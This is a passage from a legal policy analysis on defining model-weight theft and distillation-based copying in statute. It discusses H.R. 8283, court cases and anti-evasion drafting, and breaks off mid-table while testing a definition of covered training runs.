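### Identity, derivation and function

A law can test an altered copy by comparing files, by tracing where the numbers came from, or by comparing what the models do.

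| What the person has | Identical file? | Derived from the original weights? | Equivalent function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A compressed or pruned copy | No | Yes | Nearly |
| A copy with its units reordered | No | Yes | Yes |
| A copy fine-tuned for another purpose | No | Yes | Only in part |
| An average of the stolen model and another | No | Yes, in part | Depends on the result |
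| One-tenth of the file | No | Yes | No |
| A difference file or add-on | No | Yes | Only when combined with the public model |
| A rival's own model with the same test scores | No | No | Yes |

Software can compare files automatically by calculating a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each. Two different files almost never have the same hash, but changing a single weight produces a new hash. File identity is therefore far too easy to evade for the main offence, but it suits measures that need speed and certainty more than coverage, such as a duty, backed by a fine, for websites to remove exact copies of stolen weights.

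A definition based on whether the weights were derived from the original best suits an offence that carries a prison sentence, because it depends on what the accused took. Developers who train separately start from different random numbers, so their weights don't match, whereas a compressed copy still closely follows the original. If the units in a copy have been reordered, experts can often detect this by matching them to the units in the original. Logs of who copied which file can support the comparison.

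The comparison can still be disputed. In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between statistical features of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and concluded that Huawei had built on Alibaba's weights. Huawei denied it. Alibaba had released Qwen openly, so the dispute was at most about credit and licence terms, but a criminal court would face the same kind of evidence. A court shouldn't convict anyone on a single statistic without evidence that the accused had access to the original weights.

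The definition also needs to limit what counts as derived data. If a developer mixed 1% of a stolen model into its own, a court might find that nothing useful of the stolen model remained. The law can cover derived data only if it would let someone run the original model or recover a substantial part of its capabilities. This test uses function only to narrow the offence, which is safer than defining the offence by function.

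A definition based only on equivalent function would criminalise any competitor who built an equally capable model. It would also lead to the same disputes over similarity that arose under the US law on drug analogues. Equivalent function is still useful at sentencing, where a judge could treat the theft of a copy that works as well as the original more severely than the theft of a damaged one. US sentencing ranges for theft normally rise with the financial loss, which is difficult to calculate when the owner still has the weights and may not have lost any customers.

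### Insiders and openly released models

Employees who work with weights every day are the people best placed to steal them. A definition that required "unauthorised access" would miss these employees, because they are authorised to access the weights but not to copy them. Computer-access law has the same problem. The trade-secret offences avoid it by requiring that the copying or sending, rather than the access, be unauthorised. Ding was allowed to read the documents, but his employment agreement barred him from using confidential information for anything other than Google's benefit.

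This solution can go too far. An engineer who takes a model home to finish some work over the weekend may break the same company policy as a spy. But an innocent explanation is also easy to invent. When Google questioned Ding about a later set of uploads, he told the investigator that he wanted evidence of his work there. A legislature could avoid making the whole offence depend on motive by giving unauthorised copying a low maximum penalty and reserving a high one for people who transfer or use the copy, or who make it for others to transfer or use.

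Senior staff raise the opposite problem, because a chief executive may have the power to approve any transfer, including one to a company they secretly own. The law should not let people authorise themselves to copy weights for private purposes.

Openly released model weights can't be stolen. A user who breaks the licence, for example by selling a product when the licence forbids it, may owe the developer damages but hasn't taken anything secret. The FRONTIER Act makes this distinction when it requires developers to describe how they secure "nonpublic" weights, but its definition of a critical safety incident omits that word. Read literally, the definition might treat fine-tuning an open model in breach of its licence as "unauthorized" modification, and therefore as an incident. Adding "nonpublic" to the definition would prevent this.

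The statute should also define "openly released" to cover only weights that the owner made available to the public. Otherwise a thief could end the protection by posting the file. Giving weights to a thousand approved researchers, as Meta did at first with LLaMA, falls in between. The statute can treat such a release as nonpublic if each recipient had to agree not to pass the weights on.

### A model clause

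The clause below makes unauthorised copying the core of the offence and increases the penalty depending on what the person does or intends to do afterwards. "Total" has the same meaning as in the model clause on training runs. Figures in square brackets are policy choices.

1. "Protected weights" means the trained parameters of an AI model, finished or unfinished, with an actual or planned total above [10²⁴], unless the owner has made those parameters available to the public. Giving them to people who have agreed not to pass them on does not make them public.
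2. A "copy" of protected weights means any data calculated from them that would let a person, alone or with other data, run the model or recover a substantial part of its nonpublic capabilities. It makes no difference whether someone has compressed, pruned, reordered, retrained, merged, encrypted or divided the data. Parts count together if one person takes them or several people take them under a shared plan.
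3. A model's outputs, and a model trained only on those outputs, are not copies.
4. A person commits an offence by (a) making a copy, (b) transferring a copy or giving someone access to it, or (c) running or modifying a copy, if the person knows that the weights are nonpublic and that the owner has not permitted that act. Each act is a separate offence, and what matters is the person's knowledge and intention at the time of that act.
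5. Permission to see or use weights is not permission to copy them outside the owner's systems. An employee or officer cannot permit their own act for a purpose that is not the owner's.
6. Publication without the owner's permission does not end protection. However, a person who only downloads or runs, for private use, a copy that is already widely available does not commit an offence.
7. The maximum penalty is (a) [two years] for making a copy, (b) [ten years] for transferring, running or modifying one, or for making one with the intention that anyone other than the owner will use it, and (c) [15 years] for any of these acts if the person intends or knows that a foreign government, or a group planning serious violence, will obtain a copy.
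8. An attempt carries the same maximum. The prosecutor need not prove harm, financial gain, loss to the owner, or that the owner's security was adequate.

The threshold in paragraph 1 is much lower than the usual 10²⁶ because the clause places no duties on developers. A low threshold therefore does not burden small firms, and it protects efficient models such as Brook's.

The four cases below apply the clause to invented people.

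Hazel is an engineer who works on Elm's model and is allowed to use its weights. She compresses them to four bits, divides the file into 12 parts and uploads one part to a personal account every few days. Six months later she joins a rival and runs the model there.

**The competitor.** Rowan's company trains its own model from scratch, using published methods. It matches Elm's model on every test.

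Ivy, a contractor, has temporary access to a bank's secret, fine-tuned version of a large public model. She calculates the difference between the two models' weights and sells it to another bank as a two-gigabyte file.

Ash, an Elm employee who objects to secrecy, posts the full weights online and asks for no money. Thousands of people download them. A week later, a student also downloads them and runs the model at home.

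| Case | Under the model clause | Under trade-secret theft law |
|---|---|---|
| Hazel | Guilty of copying, since the parts count together and her access was not permission to take them. Running the model at the rival is a second offence, with a maximum of ten years even if she had no plan when she copied it. | Probably guilty, but the prosecutor must prove an intention to benefit someone else economically. If she formed it only later, the case depends on her later possession or use. |
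| Rowan | Not guilty, because nothing in the new model was calculated from Elm's weights. | Not guilty, because independent development is lawful. |
| Ivy | Guilty. The buyer can add the file to the public model and recover the bank's version, and her sale is a transfer. | Probably guilty, if the bank took reasonable measures to protect its version. |
| Ash and the student | Ash is guilty and faces up to ten years. The student falls within the exception for private use. | Ash could argue that he intended no economic benefit. The student could argue that the weights were no longer secret. |

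## Defining the copying of a model through its outputs

A company can copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights. It writes a large set of questions, sends them to the model through customer accounts, saves the answers and trains its own model on them. If most of the questions are about programming, the new model learns programming. A ban on stealing weights does not cover this conduct because the copier never has them. Trade-secret theft is also hard to prove when the owner sold the answers to a customer.

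In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for some 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might need, so a limit on each account would not have stopped them. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, reports a similar accusation from July, that Moonshot had covertly used Fable to build its Kimi K3 model.

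Copying a model through its outputs uses distillation, and most distillation is lawful. Developers distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and some license customers to do the same. A ban on training one model on another's outputs would also cover these lawful uses, so a definition needs a further element, such as deception or lack of permission.

In NSTM-4, a memorandum that its science adviser Michael Kratsios signed in April 2026, the White House also refers to the scale of the copying. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the White House accuses foreign entities, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. It promises to share information with AI companies, develop best practices and explore ways to hold the copiers accountable. "Industrial-scale" is clear enough for a policy statement, but a statute that used the phrase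 would have to define it.

### What H.R. 8283 counts as an attack

Congress's most detailed attempt at a definition is in the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in the House on 15 April. The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed-source model's capabilities without authorisation in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. The querying must also meet at least one of three conditions.

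| Condition | Example | Problem for the drafter |
|---|---|---|
| It circumvents technical, contractual or other access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions | Using a proxy server to hide that the user is in a blocked country | Almost any term of service could count as a "contractual" access control |
| It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials | Opening accounts under invented names | A researcher who borrows a colleague's login also meets it |
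| It violates terms that specifically prohibit using outputs to build or improve another model | Training on answers from an honestly opened account, despite a ban | Each company writes its own terms |

The bill doesn't define "capabilities". Its opening statement of policy gives weights and architecture as examples, but a copier normally gets neither. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models through ordinary queries, for under $20, but their method didn't reveal the other layers. A copier could therefore argue that it took answers, not capabilities. A court would probably disagree, because the bill is plainly about querying, but a drafter can avoid the argument by referring to outputs instead.

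"Improve" is very broad. An engineer who asks a closed model to find a bug in training software is using that model to improve another AI model. Whether that also counts as "extracting" capabilities is unclear.

Copiers rarely admit their purpose, so the bill lets officials infer it from all the circumstances. It lists four kinds of evidence:

- the volume, structure, pattern, coordination or timing of the queries
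- their concentration on specific capabilities
- the coordinated use of multiple accounts
- a correlation with the development timeline of another model

Each of these can have an innocent explanation. An airline's customer-service system sends huge numbers of similar queries, and a company that tests models for safety may concentrate on one skill for weeks. The evidence is stronger when several appear together, for example when 300 accounts take turns working through one list of programming problems and stop shortly before a rival releases a new model. But much of the evidence would come from the logs of the model's owner, who often competes with the accused.

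The bill excludes training that complies with the owner's terms, has the owner's express authorisation, or falls within a "permitted exception". It doesn't specify who must permit the exception. A university might claim that fair use under copyright law qualifies, while the owner might reply that only its own terms can create exceptions.

A model is "closed-source" under the bill only if its owner is a US person, controls access through terms of service, and has not "willingly shared" key information, such as the weights, with third parties. Taken literally, that last condition could exclude a model whose owner gives the weights to a cloud company to run. A court might read "willingly shared" to mean released publicly, but "not made available to the public" would be safer wording.

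H.R. 8283 requires the government to identify "entities of concern" that have conducted extraction attacks and to publish an AI Model Extraction Attackers List. It does not make extraction a crime. If an entity carries out a later attack, officials would vote on whether to add it to the Commerce Department's Entity List. The President could also freeze the American assets of any entity the government identified. Entities of concern include companies based in China or Russia and any foreign person anywhere who conducts an attack. An American company that conducted the same attack would face none of these measures.

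### From the April text to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money.

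In June Huizenga tried to add the measure to the annual defence authorisation bill. His text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), repeats the definition of an attack from his April bill, including the misprint "in a coordinated matter". It mainly changes who runs the system. The Commerce Department, instead of the State Department, would lead the first assessment, keep the public list and designate further countries of concern. The power to freeze assets would go to the President directly instead of through the Secretary of State.

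Offering the amendment did not guarantee it a vote. The House Rules Committee allowed more than 300 amendments to the defence bill and blocked hundreds of others, according to E&E News' *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments*. MeriTalk, a government-technology news site, reported that the House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206.

H.R. 8283 was still not law in early December 2026. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was urging Congress to pass it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders had cleared three measures for the final defence package, all concerning chips or chipmaking equipment. The final text was not yet public, so the package could still have included H.R. 8283.

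### A private contract as the trigger

The condition about terms of service has drawn the most pointed criticism. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado objects that terms of service are private contracts, which differ between companies, change often and prohibit much that is harmless. Under the bill, the same experiment could count as an attack on one company's model and as lawful research on another's. A company could also turn a foreign customer's usual work into an attack by changing its terms, without any vote in Congress.

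The bill partly answers this objection. The third condition is met only if the terms specifically prohibit using outputs to build or improve another model, so breaking a minor rule isn't enough. The government must also show that the purpose was to build or improve one, and sanctions are still discretionary. Supporters can add that many laws depend on an owner's permission. For example, the legislature defines trespass even though homeowners decide who may enter their houses.

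That comparison is convincing for false accounts, which resemble entering under a false name. It is less convincing for a customer who pays under its own name and then learns from what it bought. US trade-secret law generally lets people study a product they bought to work out how it was made, although a contract can forbid this. The penalty for breaking such a contract is normally damages, not a place on a government blacklist.

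The word "contractual" in the first condition also undermines the bill's answer. Suppose a company's terms limit each customer to one account but don't mention training. A foreign start-up that opened two accounts to collect training data might still have circumvented a contractual access control. Deleting "contractual" would solve this.

Maldonado proposes defining the conduct as intentional account fraud combined with systematic efforts to extract a model's capabilities. She would also protect open-source development, academic research and security testing, and require the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each name on the list.

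Her definition would give fair warning, since people know when they are lying about who they are. But it would not cover a foreign laboratory that openly bought access in its own name, ignored the ban on training and collected ten million answers. Whether that gap matters depends on how quickly owners notice such customers and close their accounts. A laboratory that then came back under another name would be committing account fraud.

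"Systematic" also needs a definition, and a minimum number of answers would be a poor one. In January 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues greatly improved an open model's mathematics with just 1,000 questions and worked solutions from a Google model. A better test is whether the person followed a plan to reproduce a capability, with all the accounts in the plan counted together.

### Breach of terms as computer crime

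*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) makes it difficult to prosecute copiers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for exceeding their authorised access when they have only breached terms of use, so a legislature cannot easily rely on that Act. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a number plate in a police database in return for money. He used his own login, but his department allowed searches only for police work.

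The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Van Buren had not exceeded his authorised access. A person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, and Van Buren was entitled to use the database, though not for the purpose he used it for. The majority warned that the government's interpretation would criminalise any employee who read the news on a work computer against company policy.

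A paying customer who trains on a model's answers is likewise entitled to receive them and misuses them afterwards, so under *Van Buren* the breach of terms is probably not a computer crime. The case is less helpful to someone who uses a false identity or evades a geographic block, because that person may never have had permission to access the model. But the Court left open whether limits on access must be technical or can also be set by a contract or policy.

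An earlier decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), suggests where courts might draw the line. A federal appeals court held that breaking a website's terms is not enough by itself to violate the Act, but that Power Ventures accessed Facebook without authorisation when it kept using the site after receiving a letter telling it to stop. A copier that opens new accounts after the owner has banned it is therefore more exposed to liability than one the owner has never noticed.

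*Van Buren* interprets one statute, so Congress could pass another that expressly punishes breaches of terms. Such a law might be too vague to enforce. In 2009 a federal judge in Los Angeles threw out the conviction of Lori Drew, who had helped create a false MySpace profile to deceive a teenage girl. He reasoned that people would not have fair notice of what the law prohibited if every conscious breach of a website's terms were a crime.

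### Five cases

Suppose Elm is an American company with a closed model. It blocks users in China, and its terms forbid training any model on its outputs without permission.

- Larch, a Chinese laboratory, opens 2,000 accounts under invented names, collects five million answers about programming and trains a rival model on them.
- A Canadian university team opens one account in its own name. It trains a small model on 20,000 answers to study how errors pass from one model to another.
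- Sorrel, a company in Singapore, buys a ready-made collection of Elm's answers from a broker.
- Teasel, a German developer, trains on public web pages, some of which contain answers that Elm's users posted.
- A British bank has a licence from Elm to train a smaller version of the model, which it wants to run on employees' phones.

| Case | H.R. 8283 | Account fraud plus systematic extraction |
|---|---|---|
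| Larch | An attack, which meets all three conditions | Covered |
| University | An attack, because it breaks a specific ban on training | Not covered, because the team used its real name |
| Sorrel | Probably not an attack, because Sorrel sent no queries and never accepted Elm's terms | Not covered, unless Sorrel took part in the fraud |
| Teasel | Not an attack, because Teasel never queried the model | Not covered |
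| Bank | Not an attack, because Elm authorised the training | Not covered |

The third condition extends to the university even though Canada is not a country of concern, because conducting an attack makes any foreign person an entity of concern. The government could decide not to impose sanctions, but if its assessment identified the team, the bill would require it to put the team on the public list. An exemption for research would prevent this but could also be abused. The House China committee found that intermediaries were offering access to American models to Tsinghua and Peking universities as well as to Alibaba and Tencent, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. If Larch could pay a university to collect the answers, the exemption would protect Larch too. The exemption should therefore end when researchers pass the answers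 or the trained model to a company that the owner has refused to serve.

Sorrel has found that the easiest way around the bill is to buy answers a broker already has. The public list covers anyone who "directed" an attack, which would include a company that told the broker what to ask but not one that bought existing answers. The bill has a separate category for a "fraudulent account network provider", a foreign entity that knowingly supplies accounts to get round an owner's location restrictions. A broker that sells answers instead of logins isn't supplying accounts, so intermediaries would have a reason to switch to selling answers.

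A drafter can close this gap by covering anyone who acquires answers knowing that the supplier obtained them by fraud, much as the law punishes people who knowingly receive stolen goods. The rule should not extend to everyone who later uses a model trained on those answers. Just Security points out that American companies have built products on Chinese open-weight models, and a rule that broad could cover them if one of the models turned out to be partly a copy.

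In Teasel's case, similarity between two models is weak evidence of extraction. After DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, users noticed that it sometimes called itself ChatGPT. DeepSeek might have deliberately trained the model on ChatGPT's answers, but it could also have picked them up from the many posted on the web. H.R. 8283 sensibly depends on how a developer obtained the outputs rather than on how similar the models are. The exception for public text should still be limited, because otherwise Larch could post its five million answers online and have a sister company download them.

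The bank would break its licence if it sold the small model to other banks, but Elm had permitted the training, so Elm's remedy would be a lawsuit. If the bank had obtained the licence by lying about its plans, Elm's permission should not count. The bill's exclusion for "express authorization" doesn't address permission obtained by lying.

### The October bill on guidance

The AI Cyber Defense Act, a House bill from Republican Pat Harrigan and Democrat George Whitesides, doesn't define the conduct. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would first have to decide what a distillation attack is and distinguish such attacks from the sharing among developers of open models. NIST would then develop voluntary standards for preventing the attacks.

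Writing the definition could take a long time. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, NIST would have 180 days to start working with industry, but the bill sets no deadline for finishing the standards. The stakeholders NIST would consult are businesses that develop or sell AI or supply computing power, data or technical services. Model owners might want a broad definition, but the bill doesn't require NIST to consult the academics who would want a narrower one.

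The bill does define whose attacks it covers. Johnson lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026) adds Cuba. NIST's director could also designate particular people and organisations.

A broad definition does little harm in voluntary guidance. If an owner's software wrongly flags the Canadian team, the owner can check the account and apologise. But the same definition in H.R. 8283 could put the team on a public blacklist. If Congress uses NIST's eventual definition for sanctions, it should therefore add the requirements of deception and knowledge.

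### A model clause

This clause follows Maldonado's approach, but it also covers buyers like Sorrel and copiers that return after a ban. It applies regardless of nationality. A legislature that wants to sanction only foreign parties can add that limit separately.

1. "Output extraction" means collecting outputs from an AI model, under a plan to train another model to reproduce a substantial part of its capabilities, without the owner's permission. It applies only if the owner has not made the model's weights available to the public.
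2. Output extraction is prohibited if the person knows that the owner has not permitted it and knowingly (a) uses a false identity or an account obtained by deception, (b) evades a technical or geographic block, or (c) continues after the owner has closed the person's account or told the person in writing to stop.
3. The number of outputs or accounts does not matter. Acts by affiliates, agents and others following the same plan count together.
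4. A person who acquires outputs for training, knowing that someone obtained them through prohibited extraction, is treated as having carried it out.
5. Permission that a person obtains by lying about the intended use does not count. A breach of terms of service is not enough by itself to make extraction prohibited.
6. The clause does not cover (a) outputs that an unconnected person has published, (b) the use of a model that someone else has released, or (c) research or security testing in good faith, unless the researcher gives the outputs or the trained model to someone whom the owner has refused to serve.

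## Clauses that close off evasion and how to test a draft

Someone may find a way around even a careful definition that its drafter didn't foresee. Legislatures therefore add clauses that make the law harder to evade, but often also harder to predict.

### "By whatever name called"

Under section 250 of the UK's Companies Act 2006, "director" includes "any person occupying the position of director, by whatever name called". People in that position are therefore directors even if their company calls them governors, and the phrase places almost no burden on honest companies.

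However, it doesn't prevent restructuring. In *Revenue and Customs Commissioners v Holland* (2010), Mr Holland ran 42 companies whose only director was another company, of which he was a director. When the 42 companies paid unlawful dividends, the tax authority tried to hold him responsible. The UK Supreme Court ruled three to two that he was not their director, because he had acted only as a director of the company in between.

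The phrase works best with a functional definition, because "training, by whatever name called" still leaves a court to decide what training is.

### A new legal role for whoever rebrands or modifies

The EU's AI Act places most duties for a high-risk system on its provider, normally the company that develops it and sells it under its own name. If a second company rebrands the system, each might claim that the other is the provider.

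Article 25 prevents this by making the second company the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then loses that role for that system, but must cooperate and supply the necessary information.

The rule on changed purposes partly addresses an evasion that Yew and colleagues predicted, in which a firm sells an educational system as a general-purpose one. But the rule can put the duties on the wrong party. A school that used the system to mark exams could become the provider, although the firm chose the misleading label. The firm doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one. A drafter could withhold that exemption from a firm that knew, or should have known, how its customers were using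 the system.

The Act's definition of "substantial modification" leaves another gap. It generally excludes changes that the provider planned in its original assessment, so providers have a reason to plan for as many changes as possible.

### A presumption the developer may rebut

Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act combine the threshold of 10²⁵ operations with a presumption that the developer can rebut. The developer must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments", which the European Commission can reject.

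Under a presumption, a developer gains nothing by testing its model badly, because missing evidence counts against the developer, which is also best able to produce it. The drawback is that developers of harmless models have to prove a negative to officials who may know less about the models than the developers do.

### A general anti-avoidance rule

Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held 1,000 shares in another business. If the company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. On 18 September 1928 she formed a new company, Averill, and three days later her old company transferred the shares to it. On 24 September she dissolved Averill, received the shares and immediately sold them. She claimed that this was a corporate reorganisation and paid the lower tax on a capital gain.

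The tax statute defined "reorganization" to include a transfer of assets between two companies under the same control, and Gregory's transfer fitted that wording. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the US Supreme Court held that the transfer was not a reorganisation, because it had no business purpose and Averill, the company that received the assets, had never done anything else. The Court also accepted that people may reduce their taxes by lawful means.

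An AI developer could do something similar by forming a company that trains a model for two months, hands over the weights and closes. A general anti-avoidance rule would allow a regulator to ignore the company. But a rule that depended only on purpose would also cover a developer that avoided the law's duties by training a smaller model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which the threshold allows.

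The UK's general anti-abuse rule, in the Finance Act 2013, applies only if gaining a tax advantage was a main purpose of the arrangement and the arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action", given the policy of the tax rules and any contrived or abnormal steps. The tax authority has to prove both, and must ask an independent panel for its opinion before using the rule. Since 2016, taxpayers who lose can face a penalty of 60% of the tax advantage.

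The two-month company would probably fail that test and the smaller model would pass. The test is uncertain, because nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable way to organise a training project. It also depends on knowing the law's policy. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends stating a rule's purpose clearly in its text, which would give judges a better basis for identifying abuse.

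### An offence of structuring

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Customers responded by splitting their deposits, so in 1986 Congress made it illegal to structure a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirement (31 U.S.C. 5324).

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf brought $100,000 in cash to a casino in Reno to pay part of a gambling debt. The casino told him it would have to report the cash but not a cashier's cheque. It lent him a limousine and an employee, and he went from bank to bank buying cheques for just under $10,000 each.

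A jury convicted Ratzlaf of structuring, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). The law punished only people who violated it "willfully", and the majority held that prosecutors therefore had to prove he knew structuring was illegal, not just that banks had to report large payments. The majority noted that somebody might split a deposit for other reasons, such as hiding money from a former spouse. Within months, Congress removed the wilfulness requirement for structuring. Prosecutors now have to prove that the defendant knew about the reporting duty and meant to evade it.

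The wider offence also affected people who had earned their money legally. Federal agents seized bank accounts from small businesses that had kept their deposits below $10,000. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of these cases and found that about nine in ten involved money from legal sources. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

A structuring offence for AI should punish splitting a project into parts, not running a smaller project. It should supplement a rule that adds up work across stages and affiliates, because that rule lets the regulator count the whole project without proving anyone's purpose. It is less clear whether criminal law can accept the other clauses in this section.

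A drafter could adapt the five clauses as follows:

| Clause | Possible wording in an AI law |
|---|---|
| Whatever the name | "... all computation that sets or changes the weights of a model, whatever anyone calls it" |
| New legal role | "A person who supplies a covered model under its own name has the developer's duties for that model, jointly with the developer." |
| Presumption | "A model above [10²⁶] operations is presumed to present a catastrophic risk unless the developer shows that it does not." |
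| Anti-avoidance | "The regulator may disregard an arrangement if avoiding this Act was a main purpose of it and no reasonable developer would regard it as a reasonable way to develop a model." |
| Structuring | "A person must not divide a training project between runs, companies or countries for the purpose of avoiding a report under this Act." |

The word "jointly" departs from Article 25. It stops the original developer from shedding its duties by finding a small company to rebrand the model.

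### Chips that never cross the border

US controls on AI chips have had to address first substitution, then restructuring. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 chips to stay under the 2022 limit on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), the government replaced that measure in October 2023 with performance density, which relates a chip's computing power to its size. It also required notification for some chips below the new limit that "contravene the original intention of the rule".

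Companies in China could still rent the restricted chips in other countries. The 2023 rule covered chips sent to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly cover renting. Covington's *US Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) notes that the rule did not restrict companies that rent out computing, and that regulators only asked for comments on doing so.

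The gap came from an older interpretation. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity was not subject to export rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's reasoning that the supplier "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The controls depended on a transfer, and a customer who rents a chip receives only the results of its calculations.

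The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Its stated aim is to stop certain foreign companies from using overseas data centres to train advanced models. Under new section 744.24, anyone who exports chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre where covered companies can or will be able to use combined computing power above 12 million TPP. Covered companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo.

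TPP, or total processing performance, multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that does twice as many operations at half the precision gets the same score. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips together exceed the threshold.

The rule combines several anti-evasion clauses:

| What the rule does | Evasion it answers | What may still escape |
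|---|---|---|
| Adds up access across "linked data centers", including digitally linked ones | Spreading chips over several sites | Renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, unless the renter's own software links them |
| Treats a change to a prohibited use as a transfer | Installing chips for permitted customers, then renting them to covered companies | Renting in the United States, because those chips never left the country |
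| Presumes knowledge if a data centre will not provide enough customer information | Sellers who take care not to ask | False information that looks complete |
| Looks at a customer's ultimate parent | Renting through a foreign subsidiary | Arguably, a company with its headquarters in Singapore that Chinese individuals own directly |
| Includes a customer that trains models for a covered company | Renting through an intermediary | An intermediary whose own customers the operator cannot identify |

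The rule's exception for recommendation systems applies only if the system is "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" commercial products or content and cannot generate anything new. A social media company that used spare capacity to train a chatbot would lose the exception.

For companies, the main burden is finding out who their customers' customers are. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that data centres already supplying a "significant volume" of computing to covered companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence to continue. The rule does not expressly define "significant volume", and it is unclear whether an operator must add together the amounts it supplies to separate covered customers.

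The government also claims that the 2023 wording already required a licence where a covered company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the government's statements about past arrangements contestable. If "for an entity" always had this meaning, companies that relied on the earlier advice were breaking the law without knowing it. Closing a gap by reinterpreting old wording gives people less warning than adding new wording that applies only from then on.

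A court may ask whether the agency had the power to close this gap. The agency's statute covers exports, re-exports and transfers of items, and under *Loper Bright* a judge would decide independently whether a chip that stays in the same rack has been "transferred". WilmerHale points out that the agency had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it thought it needed the bill. Congress hasn't passed that bill. The updated AI OVERWATCH Act, which Lau and colleagues describe, would permanently ban remote access from China to the most advanced chips.

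A well-drafted clause has no effect while it is suspended. Swanson (2025), in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, reports that the Commerce Department's rule on companies at least half owned by listed ones has been on hold since trade negotiations with China in 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027.

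### Signs of a bad definition

A drafter can find some faults just by reading the definition. Naming a technique is one warning sign. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited placing nuclear weapons "in orbit" around the Earth. As the Institute for Law & AI recounts, the Soviet Union developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circle, so they were never legally in orbit. In 1979 the Soviet Union agreed to a ban that named such missiles.

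A definition is also weak if it depends on how the regulated company describes its own activity. The AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. Those documents are useful evidence, but a regulator should also be able to consider who buys the system and what they do with it.

Finally, some definitions can't be applied until the activity is over. A developer can't comply with a duty to report a training run in advance if it can tell only from the finished model whether the duty applied.

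### Testing a draft on fifteen cases

To test a draft definition, the drafter lists ways to evade it and innocent activities that resemble what it covers. Before applying the wording, the drafter writes down whether the definition should cover each one. If the wording gives an unclear result, the draft fails that case, because evasive developers can exploit the ambiguity and it leaves honest developers unsure whether they are covered.

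Suppose a law requires developers to notify a regulator before starting a covered training run. The first draft of the definition reads:

"Covered training run" means the pretraining and fine-tuning of an AI model by one developer, using more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations in total.

Juniper, a fictional developer, wants to build a model using 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations without telling the regulator. The law should cover all ten of its ideas for doing so and none of the five innocent activities that follow.

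| Case | Result under the first draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Juniper calls the last 3 × 10²⁵ operations "optimisation" | Doubtful | The draft doesn't define fine-tuning |
| 2. It uses reinforcement learning for those operations | Not covered | The draft doesn't name reinforcement learning |
| 3. It does a third of the arithmetic with integers | Not covered | Only floating-point operations count |
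| 4. A sister company does half the work | Not covered | The draft counts one developer |
| 5. A contractor does the last quarter | Doubtful | The contractor may be a separate developer |
| 6. Juniper releases the model after 9 × 10²⁵ operations, then continues training it under a new name | Doubtful | The result may be a second model |
| 7. It trains two models with 6 × 10²⁵ operations each and averages their weights | Not covered | Each model has its own total |
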